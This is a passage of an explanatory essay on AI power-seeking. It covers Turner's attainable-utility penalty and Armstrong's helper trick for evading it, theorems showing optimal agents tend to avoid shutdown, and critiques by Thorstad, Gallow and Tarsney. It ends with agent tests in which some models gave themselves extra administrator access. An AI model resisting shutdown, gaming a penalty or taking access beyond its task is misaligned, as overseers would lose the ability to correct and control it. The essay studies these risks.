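- D is the total it could expect if it did nothing for one step and then acted as well as possible.

The task reward is what the agent earns immediately. Turner left it out of A and B so that the agent wouldn't be penalized for collecting it. The "max" means that only gains in ability are penalized, since he wanted the agent to be free to follow mild plans that leave it less able to do its task. The divisor, C − D, is how much the agent loses by wasting a step. It keeps the penalty from shrinking to nothing when one step makes little difference, for instance when the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes and the agent acts now to prevent it. As before, λ sets how strict the penalty is.

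Suppose the paperclip agent expects to make 100 clips in total if it acts optimally, and 98 if it does nothing for the first step. If it makes a clip now, it can still make 98 more, the same as if it had done nothing, so it incurs no penalty. If it installs a new machine, it makes no clips now but can make 100 later, which is 2 more than if it had done nothing. The penalty is λ times this gain, divided by the 2 clips the agent would lose by doing nothing, which equals λ. If it orders a spare part that raises the number it can make later from 98 to 98.5, the penalty is λ/4.

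Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, found a way around the penalty. The agent builds a helper and programs it to hold the agent back for one turn if the work finishes on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. After that, the helper pursues the agent's goal at full strength. At every step, building and resting lead to the same expected reward, so the agent incurs no penalty for creating something very powerful. Turner largely accepted the objection.

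### Doing nothing or optimizing the reward

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic criticism, which she credited partly to Shah. When the task reward also defines the penalty, the two directly conflict. She expected the agent to either do nothing or simply optimize the reward, depending on how strict the penalty was.

Suppose that in the paperclip example every plan's power gain is exactly a tenth of its value, because the only way to make more paperclips is to become better at making them. The AI then picks the most valuable plan for any c below 10, however much power that plan gains, and does nothing for any c above 10. Turner's formula avoids a perfect match between power and value by ignoring immediate reward, but a task whose rewards come only after a long period of preparation would come close to one.

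Shah's version of the objection was that he could not tell what it means to optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it, unless the agent just takes the nearest reward. Turner compared this to running a factory for a boss who wants many paperclips this month but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy another factory, make the workers stay longer or switch to better steel, and how anyone could cure cancer under such a rule. The manager's instructions are reasonably clear because the boss listed what is forbidden, but a general formula has to work without such a list.

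Krakovna also doubted that the formula would catch every disaster. She imagined an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. The formula would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but no setting of λ would penalize it for letting a virus escape if the resulting pandemic did not help it design more viruses.

Turner had tested the formula in only one small grid world, where the agent could disable its own off switch. The agent did so only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas with an earlier version of the formula it did so at any λ up to 1. This was an improvement, but the grid contained no ambitious task. Krakovna proposed a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should lead the agent to choose the first option at some setting, instead of only ever choosing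 one of the other two.

### What Turner expected

Turner attached probabilities to his main claims when he finished this series of essays in 2020:

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility describes how people feel the impact of events | 95% |
| An ideal power penalty prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture below is true | 85% |
| Powerful agents trained on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
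| Badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they reward gaining power (his conjecture) | 70% |
| Some version of the method solves side effects for a very wide class of real tasks, for agents below human ability | 65% |
| For superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's ability at its own goal beats penalizing gains at other goals | 65% |
| A simple formula exists that avoids catastrophe, provided the agent adopts the objective it encodes | 25% |

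Multiplying the 70% by the 85% gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and an ideal penalty prevents catastrophe, much higher than the 25% for an actual formula. In a later note on the essay containing his formula, Turner called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. This weakens the estimates that depend on that assumption.

These probabilities don't measure how much useful work a penalized agent could do. Turner expected a steep "alignment tax", meaning the performance that developers give up to make a system safe, except on jobs of limited scope, such as putting apples on plates. He called his formula reasonably competitive, but he meant that computing it takes little more than the ability to predict how well the agent could do its main task. The performance is lost because the penalty makes the agent give up plans that would gain it power.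 Extra power keeps improving the results of open-ended work, whereas an apple on a plate has a fixed value that a takeover cannot increase.

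## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Wentworth claimed, without proof, that most workable plans for a hard project include acquiring resources. The power-seeking theorems prove a related claim, that for most goals in a defined set, the best policy keeps or gains options. They hold for simplified agents in simplified worlds, and their meaning depends on how the researchers define power, goals and "most".

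### Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues use the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts one step at a time. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent always knows which state it is in.

Rewards in this model depend only on the state, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts nine-tenths as much as the same reward now. The optimal policy for a reward function earns the highest utility the agent can attain.

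Suppose a robot in a corridor can enter either an "off" state, which it can never leave, or a workshop with two benches, where at each step it can stay at its bench or move to the other one. Turner and colleagues first describe an environment like this without rewards, then ask what an optimal agent would do under many different reward functions.

### The definition of power

Their definition of the power an agent has in state s is:

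POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over R of [V(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from some chosen distribution, and V(R, s, γ) is the agent's attainable utility if it starts in s and pursues R. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent collects it whatever it does. The factor in front turns a total over time into something like an average reward per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

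Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A robot that is off collects the off state's reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the robot's power is 1/2. A robot at a bench can go to the bench with the higher reward and stay there. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so this robot's power is 2/3. If it could choose among nine places to stay, its power would be 9/10.

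If an agent is patient, moves it can undo hardly change its power. Turner and colleagues prove that when two states lead to each other in one step, their powers differ by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So an AI that can get a password in one step and give it up in the next has almost the same power with or without it, because the definition already counts what the AI could easily obtain. Large changes in power come from choices that are hard to reverse, such as entering the off state.

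The definition also assumes that the agent acts as well as possible. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win. In their example, going left leads to two end states that are easy to find. Going right leads to one that is easy to find and two that can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number. With the same uniform rewards and γ = 1, an ideal agent has more power on the right (3/4 against 2/3), but an agent that will never find the two hidden actions has more power on the left (2/3 against 1/2). The paper offers a modified definition for such agents, based on the best policy the agent knows for each goal.

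### What "most reward functions" means

Power depends on the chosen distribution of rewards. If only the off state ever carries a reward, the off state gives the robot the most power. No theorem could show that the workshop gives more power under every distribution, so Turner and colleagues prove claims about most distributions, defining "most" by counting.

A reward function that gives 10 to one state, 5 to another and 0 to a third has six permutations, one for each way of arranging the three numbers among the states. A claim that X is greater than Y holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations make X greater as make Y greater. Turner and colleagues write this as X ≥most Y, and they apply the same count to distributions over reward functions.

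This definition is met even when equal numbers of permutations favor each side, although the paper gives further conditions under which the reverse claim fails. The definition also gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write a good reward function, so some permutations are more likely than others to be used in a real system.

### The theorems

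Each policy the agent could follow from state s produces a future, which the paper records as the discounted number of visits to each state. Call the set of these futures F(s). F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if relabeling some pairs of states turns every future available from s′ into one available from s. The theorem about power is:

If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ.

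Swapping the labels "off" and "first bench" turns "stay off forever" into "stay at the first bench forever", which the robot can do from that bench. For most reward functions, the robot therefore has at least as much power at the first bench as in the off state.

The other main theorem is about what optimal agents do. Suppose an agent in state s is choosing between actions a and a′, and can reach the places they lead to only by taking one of them now. Let F(a) be the futures that begin with action a, and let P(a, γ) be the probability that a is optimal for a reward function drawn from the distribution. Then:

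If F(a) contains a copy of F(a′), then P(a, γ) ≥most P(a′, γ) for every γ.

Few environments have symmetries this exact, so Turner and colleagues also prove a version for γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The route then doesn't matter, so the theorem compares sets of places where the agent could end up. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the agent's remaining long-run options, optimal agents tend to end up in the larger set.

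This applies directly to shutdown, because a model usually represents shutdown as a single state with no way out, while other actions keep many final states within reach. The paper's example is a moment in the video game Pac-Man when going left kills the player and going elsewhere leaves thousands of outcomes reachable. For most reward functions, the optimal agent doesn't go left, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

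### One shutdown state among several end states

A simple example illustrates the arithmetic behind these results. Suppose an agent must finish in one of three end states, one of which is shutdown, and their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown has a one-in-three chance of being best. Counting permutations gives the same answer. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, two of the six permutations assign the 10 to shutdown.

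Ten different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and nine other end states in 3,628,800 ways, and 362,880 of these, or one in ten, give shutdown the highest reward. With n other end states, shutdown is best in 1 of every n + 1 assignments.

The agent in this example avoids shutdown nine times in ten because the highest reward is usually somewhere else, not because it has a special interest in staying on. The example also doesn't show that the agent gains anything along the way. The nine other end states could be nine paint colors for the same car, and the agent could stop work after painting it. The result depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Merging the nine colors into one state with a single reward would make shutdown best half the time. Critics including Thorstad (2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*) doubt that one can learn much from such counts about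 how a particular agent will behave.

The best route also doesn't always pass through the more powerful position. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a state with three possible long-run outcomes, and another leads to a state with only two of the three. With uniform rewards, the first state gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But going to the first state is optimal only one time in three, when the extra outcome is the best one. Otherwise the agent can reach the best outcome sooner through the second state, just as it is better to skip the upgrade to Turner's teleporter when upgrading takes longer than it saves.

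### What Turner and colleagues leave unproved

The theorems concern keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents tend to take power from others. This is the most important gap for a power penalty, because an AI that only avoids being switched off mid-task is very different from one that buys up the steel supply.

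Turner et al. also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe everything that matters. Irregular randomness in an environment can also break the symmetries that the theorems need. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic settings, but say that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

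Some options also can't be ranked by how much power they give an agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations, no notion of power that could serve as a goal for most agents can rank the agent's options. In those situations, instrumental convergence doesn't predict what the agent will do. According to the paper, predictions should be better when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could seize control of the world's steel might be close to that situation, but an agent choosing between two suppliers isn't.

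### When an agent takes resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a different model, which represents resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent's resources determine which actions it can take in each. Some actions produce more resources than they use, as building solar panels eventually does. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it may be indifferent to some regions, including the one where people live.

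Their main theorem is, roughly, that an agent will always take resources from a region it is indifferent to if it can extract them without a lasting loss and those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Under a further theorem, an agent that cares somewhat about the region will still take resources from it if they are worth more to the agent than the most it could lose by changing the region.

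In a small version of their toy example, each region contains bits, which are 0 or 1. Burning a bit destroys it and produces one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts with four 0s, and a neighboring region also has four bits. Using only its own bits, the agent can burn two and use the energy to change the other two, ending with two 1s. If it burns all four of its neighbor's bits instead, it can change all four of its own and end with four 1s. Unless leaving the neighboring region alone is worth at least as much to the agent as those two additional 1s, it will take something from there.

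If the agent's region starts with four 1s, its neighbor's energy can't improve the result. The main theorem then no longer applies, and leaving the neighbor alone is one of the optimal strategies. A principal can create a similar situation by setting a bounded task and providing enough resources to finish it. This protection is weak, because burning the neighbor's bits is also optimal for an agent that is indifferent to them. A small penalty for burning them would break the tie.

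The model assumes the agent finds the best possible strategy, which requires it to be more or less omniscient. It also treats the regions as independent and the agent as separate from its environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this separation makes self-preservation awkward to analyze. Their proofs also rely on extra resources never being a disadvantage to the agent, which a power penalty is meant to change.

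### Agents that don't optimize

Real systems don't choose perfectly, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the same tendency arises from other ways of choosing if they are retargetable. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if swapping rewards between outcomes redirects its choice from the first set to the second. If n different swaps do this, and no two of them lead to the same new reward function, at least n times as many permutations of the reward function favor the second set as favor the first. This confirms a conjecture in the earlier paper that a larger set of options makes the tendency proportionally stronger.

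The Pac-Man example now has three outcomes: immediate death, a cherry and an apple. Their rewards are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability that an agent chooses death when death's reward is 10, 5 or 0. Each column covers two of the six ways to assign the rewards.

| Decision rule | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
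| Choose the worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose at random, strongly favoring higher rewards | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each rule chooses death one time in three on average, the same as an agent that picks an outcome at random. Agents therefore tend to survive, even when they try to get the worst result, because they survive in two of the three possible outcomes. Some researchers hope that the last rule in the table, satisficing, would make AI safer, because a satisficing agent accepts any result that is good enough. By this count, it avoids shutdown as often as an optimizer does.

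A power penalty changes the count. Suppose the designers subtract 6 from the score of either fruit, because staying alive gives the agent more power than dying. An agent that picks the highest score now chooses death when death is worth 10, and also when it is worth 5, because the best fruit then scores only 4. It dies in four of the six permutations instead of two. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem covers rules that depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. It doesn't cover a penalized rule, because the penalties stay on the fruit when the rewards are swapped. The theorems help explain why someone might want a penalty, but they don't show that a penalty would fail.

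The prediction also depends on whether rewards are for actions or for the situations they lead to. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If the rewards are for actions, four times as many permutations favor one of the other four actions as favor the ladder. But if the rewards are for the situations the player ends up in, and the player dies unless it climbs down, most permutations favor the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice.

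Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. DQN, an early method for training game-playing agents, never learned to leave the game's first room, so no change of rewards could send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later method, explores the game far better. If they are right, the tendency to seek power should become stronger as training improves, unless the resulting system is aligned with human interests, which they list as one case where their results are not a concern.

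### Agents shaped by training

The counts so far ignore that training is supposed to make some goals much more likely than others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals for which an agent's behavior during training was optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

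Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. Swapping the rewards of states it never visited in training doesn't affect whether a goal fits the training. Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best choice, and its reward for shutdown is swapped with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it collects the other state's reward on every visit. At γ = 0.9, a state the agent can enter at once and never leave is worth ten times its reward, so after the swap the agent prefers to stay on.

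If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With two states, the proportion is at least two-thirds, and with nine, it is at least nine-tenths, as in the example with end states.

To simplify the problem, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal during training, and that this goal is a random choice from all those that fit the training. The environment is finite, rewards are never negative, and γ is high enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single large reward. They also assume that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it knew in training. The result depends heavily on this last assumption, because it means that training places no limit on the rewards of any state the agent could still reach. An AI that keeps accounts for a new client would probably meet many situations that resemble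 its training, so its training could rule out some of the goals that the theorem counts.

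## Whether the theorems apply to tasks people assign

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions and give every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, but people assign specific tasks. When a manager asks an AI to file the quarterly report, her wording largely determines whether the AI does best by stopping or by carrying on.

### One report or as many as possible

Suppose an AI can file one report per step. After the first report, it can shut down for good or keep running and file more. It discounts later rewards at γ = 0.9. The table gives its total reward under three versions of the task.

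| Task | Reward for the first report | Reward for each later report | Charge for each further step | Total if it stops after one | Total if it runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File this report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| File this report, then stop | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.91 |
| File as many reports as possible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

An open-ended agent that stops after one report gets only a tenth of the reward it could have earned. Under the plain instruction to file the report, stopping and continuing earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Stopping is strictly best only in the middle row, where the designers have written "then stop" into the reward as a small penalty for every step the AI keeps running.

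All three reward functions belong to the sets that the theorems cover. If someone shuffled the middle row's rewards among the AI's possible situations, most of the shuffled versions would usually favor staying on. But the manager assigned the unshuffled version, under which the AI files the report and shuts down.

Even this AI has a reason to stay on until it has filed the report. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and adds that survival helps the coffee fetcher only until it has fetched the coffee. Goals with a broad scope give an AI reason to survive for much longer. The incentive to survive can differ greatly even between two bounded tasks. If there is a 1% chance at each step that someone switches the AI off, a five-step report fails about 5% of the time and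 a 500-step project fails more than 99% of the time. The AI on the long project therefore has about twenty times as much to gain from preventing shutdown.

Clark (2026) makes this point in *The Veto Variable* without counting goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes the agent less likely to achieve it, whatever other goals the agent might have had. The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. An agent that is unsure what its principal wants may prefer to let people switch it off. Clark also grants that knowing the direction of an effect but not its size is enough to identify an incentive, but not to predict what the agent will do. For a report that takes five steps, the incentive is small, and resisting shutdown could easily set the AI back more than it helps.

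### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predictions of catastrophe need the third claim, and he argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not establish it.

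The theorems prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this matters mainly at a later stage of the argument, because it explains why people could not switch off an AI that was already trying to take over. It does not explain why an AI would try. Keeping options open does not necessarily require taking as many resources as possible, since an agent that disempowers people may lose options by having fewer others to deal with. The theorems' use of the word "power" does not show that an AI would try to take over either, because an agent could seek power in their sense to benefit humanity or to drink green tea.

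This objection weakens a forecast of catastrophe more than the case for a power penalty. An AI that keeps itself running after its principal has tried to switch it off has retained power, even if it takes nothing else. But critics who want to use the theorems to show that an AI building factories must also buy up the steel supply need a step that Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove.

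Thorstad next objects with a counterexample that replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave, and each state stands for some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Suppose the robot in the corridor has two benches in its workshop and eight Dreamland states instead of an off state. If the ten rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the highest is in Dreamland eight times in ten, and a very patient robot will go there.

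Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could solve the shutdown problem by offering it to them. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would value the whole network about as much as a single off state. Thorstad sympathizes with this answer, but points out that it gives up counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. A defender could reply that real-world states outside the off state differ in ways that matter to most goals, unlike the states in Dreamland. That is plausible, but it rests on a judgment about which differences agents will care about, and the theorems don't provide that judgment.

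His last objection concerns the shuffling itself. He describes an agent in a small environment with eight states, including shutdown. It values shutdown at 3 and the other seven states at 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the other values would make it prefer one of two rooms instead, and shutdown receives the 3 in only one of every eight arrangements, but the agent still shuts down because it acts on the values it has.

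The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad doubts that it could, and compares the agent's situation to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 lowers the share of arrangements in which helping her comes out best from a half to a quarter, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

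For assigned work, the objection is that instructions and training push an AI toward particular goals. Thorstad (2024) makes an earlier version of this argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and that a theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that designers should exercise some judgment.

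The strength of the objection depends on how well the AI was trained. Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors to test treatments. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which listed sensible strategies and refused to infect anyone. That is some evidence that current systems understand what people mean, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a model does during a long task. Turner's more basic reply is that an AI may understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Thorstad accepts the distinction but says that anyone who expects the motivation to be missing has to argue for it. The theorems do not provide that argument. Krakovna and Kramar's result about trained agents comes closest, but it applies only to situations that training left unconstrained.

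### Agents with random desires

Even if an AI's goals were random, they might not lead it to take resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that nobody knows anything about what she wants. Knowing how much she likes one possible future doesn't help predict how much she likes another, and no future is more likely than the rest to please her.

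Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. So if she can take some resources or leave them alone, her random desires give her a 50% chance of taking them. With three or more actions, the odds can differ. She is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, because an action with one certain result can be very good or very bad for her, while the value of an action with many possible results averages out toward the middle. In Gallow's example with three actions, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that each of three actions has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, and each of four at least 12.5%.

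He finds two further biases in choices that unfold over time. In many simple cases, Sia tends to keep her present desires, since a changed version of her might not choose what she now wants. She also tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one per day, and taking one ends the game. If she commits to a plan at the start, she is equally likely to favor each of the five plans, four of which begin by waiting.

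This looks like the theorems' result about keeping options open, but Gallow shows that it is not a bias toward staying alive. In another game, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible plans, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. A bias also doesn't make any particular action likely. A person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

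Gallow also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

These results weaken the claim that power-seeking is a default, but like the theorems, they don't describe assigned tasks. Gallow raises the possibility that training an AI for a task makes it want to do that task, but sets this aside to give the instrumental convergence thesis its best chance.

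### When great power is within reach

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to that thesis. He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If a resource such as money or computing capacity widened that range in every direction, any agent with preferences would choose to have it and accept a small risk to get it. Real choices rarely work like this, because most actions make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder.

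His proof that nobody can always rank such choices by power uses two kinds of agent, each choosing between two actions when there are four possible outcomes. The first action lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent, which wants only to avoid one outcome, does best with the first action, since the second would leave a 1/6 chance of that outcome. A hard-to-please agent, which wants only one outcome, does best with the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So neither action gives more power in a sense that predicts both agents' choices.

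A bounded task tends to make an agent easy to please. If an AI has to file one report, it values nearly all futures in which the report is filed equally, and it only has to guard against the few in which something goes wrong. An AI told to file as many reports as possible is hard to please, because almost every future falls short of the best one.

Tarsney thinks an agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would tempt agents with very different goals. He names two exceptions: agents whose prospects are already very good without such power, and agents that would have to give up a lot to pursue it. An AI with a 99% chance of filing its report falls under the first exception, since absolute power could raise that chance by at most one percentage point. He also thinks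 we could learn little from the thesis about AI agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power carries great risks.

### An agent that wants to be certain

The best reply to the argument that bounded tasks give an AI no reason to seek power is that an AI that maximizes its probability of finishing benefits from extra resources even when the task has a clear end. If those resources raise the probability by only one percentage point, an agent that cares about nothing else will still want them.

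Suppose the AI files the report normally and succeeds with probability 0.99. With a second internet connection, a copy of itself on another machine and control of the filing office's server, it succeeds with probability 0.999. The report is worth 1, so the extra resources are worth 0.009. If the AI loses 0.02 on the same scale by acquiring them, it files the report normally. If it loses only 0.001, it takes them. Reducing its risk of failure tenfold again, from 0.001 to 0.0001, would be worth another 0.0009, which is less than a further loss of 0.001, so it stops there. If it lost nothing by acquiring resources, more would always be useful. Arbital's *Low impact* illustrates the same behavior with the old tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks keep filling a cauldron that is already full, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is.

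Minsky's machine, which turns the planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture, is the extreme case. Turner explains its behavior entirely by its search for the plan most likely to produce a proof. The machine may correctly predict that people would object, but leaving them computers or raw materials would make a proof less likely. Turner expects most formal objectives to have similar results, which is a stronger claim than his theorems support.

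Even for a bounded task such as finding a proof, the strength of the incentive to gain power depends on how hard the task is. A machine with a 99% chance of finding the proof on rented computers can add at most one percentage point by using the rest of the planet's resources, while a machine with a 5% chance might add as many as 95.

A power penalty is also harder to set for difficult tasks. Suppose the ordinary plan has a power gain of 1, seizing the world's computers has a power gain of 200 and makes success certain, and the AI's score is its probability of success minus c times its power gain. On the easy problem, the ordinary plan scores highest whenever c is between about 0.00005 and 0.99, so designers could be wrong by a factor of thousands. On the hard problem, it scores highest only when c is between about 0.005 and 0.05. These numbers are invented, but the margin shrinks for any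 task that the AI would probably fail by ordinary means, which may well include curing cancer.

### Satisficing, costs and limited search

Having the AI satisfice reduces its incentive to gain power but doesn't rule out plans that do so. If a 95% chance of success is good enough, the AI has no need to raise its chance from 99% to 99.9%. But seizing every computer on earth also passes a 95% test, and so does building a second AI that maximizes the probability of success. If the AI chooses at random among twenty passing plans, three of which gain a lot of power, it picks one of those three 15% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli found the same weakness when they counted goals, since their satisficing agent avoided shutdown as often as an optimizer. Designers could have the AI choose the passing plan that gains the least power, but they would then need a way to measure power, as they would for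 a power penalty.

Penalty terms work better in theory. In the report example, a penalty of 0.001 for each round of extra resources stops the AI after one round. But it is hard to penalize the right things. An AI penalized for its computing time has a reason to use computers that the penalty doesn't cover. Broader penalties, for any change the AI makes to the world, can fail in other ways. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. If the penalty depends on how many things an action affects, and every action affects everything at least slightly, all plans receive the same penalty and it has no effect on the AI's choice. Two AIs that would each take over the job if the other stopped could both calculate that their own work makes no difference. And if a penalty rules out the AI's preferred plan, its next choice may be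 a close variant that the penalty's definition misses.

Turner's penalty avoids some of these problems, but its success also depends on how it is defined. Armstrong showed that an agent can get around the penalty by building a helper.

Limiting the search is the most practical of the three. An AI that looks at a handful of ways to file a report and uses the first good one will almost never consider seizing a server, because it finds the ordinary ways first and they work. A deadline has a similar effect, since gathering resources takes time, as in Gallow's errand for milk. But in Russell's cancer example, the demand for speed makes the drastic plan more attractive, because infecting everyone is the fastest way to run the trials. A limited search also works least well where people would pay most for the result. If the first hundred plans for curing cancer all fail, the AI has to keep looking,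 and Wentworth claims that most of the plans it eventually finds will involve acquiring resources. More capable systems will also consider more plans, including ones their designers never imagined.

### Which assignments the theorems inform

The theorems have little bearing on a short task with a clear end that the AI can almost certainly finish with what its principal provides. An AI that files one report has a small reason to avoid shutdown until it finishes and, if its objective penalizes continuing to run, a reason to stop afterward. Much office work is like this, as long as the principal assigns it one piece at a time.

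The theorems apply most naturally to open-ended assignments. An AI told to maximize a company's profit can always do better by continuing to operate. The theorems are probably right that such an AI would tend to seek power, though they don't establish how much it would take or from whom. Standing jobs, such as watching over a network for as long as the company exists, are harder to classify. The company wants the AI to stay on, so staying on is no sign of trouble. But the company also wants to be able to replace the AI with a better one, and an AI rewarded only for its own months of good service has a reason to resist replacement. It has much less reason to resist if its objective rewards a secure network, whoever protects it.

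For hard tasks with a clear end, such as proving a famous conjecture or finding a cure, the counting argument adds little. The argument from certainty applies directly, and extra resources may help a lot. But it shows only that the plan most likely to succeed gains power. A principal who can supply the computers and will accept a somewhat lower chance of success may not need that plan.

The theorems are most useful when the AI's goal differs from the one it was assigned. A firm can ask for one report and unknowingly use a system that learned some other goal in training. The wording of the task then offers no protection, and because nobody knows the system's goal, it makes more sense to ask what most goals would lead an agent to do.

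## Tests of whether AI agents take more than a task needs

Researchers can't read a language model's goals directly, but they can give it a task, leave extra access or resources within its reach, and record what the model takes. In these tests, the models run commands or call software tools and use the results to decide what to do next.

Only access that a task requires supports the critics' claim that valuable work needs power. Correcting a customer's record, for example, requires write access to the database. If the agent also copies the administrator's password to make success more likely, the password may help, but the task doesn't require it. If it goes on to correct the records of customers nobody mentioned, it has misunderstood the limits of the task.

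### Extra access that no task required

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examined whether language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looked for such goals in agents that administered a Linux computer. Its tasks did not require extra power, but extra power might look useful to the agent. For example, an agent that has to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself permanent administrator rights.

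Seven models each worked through a sequence of ten jobs ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs. Another language model judged the records and flagged 51 jobs, or 1.8%, as power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. Corrected for the judge's errors, the rate was zero for Grok 4 Fast, about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.6 also had the highest completion rate, between 75% and 81%, so the most successful agent was not the one that sought the most power. Warning the agents that operators would terminate any agent with a pass rate below 70% did not raise the overall rate of power-seeking, which was 1% with the warning alone and 2% without it.

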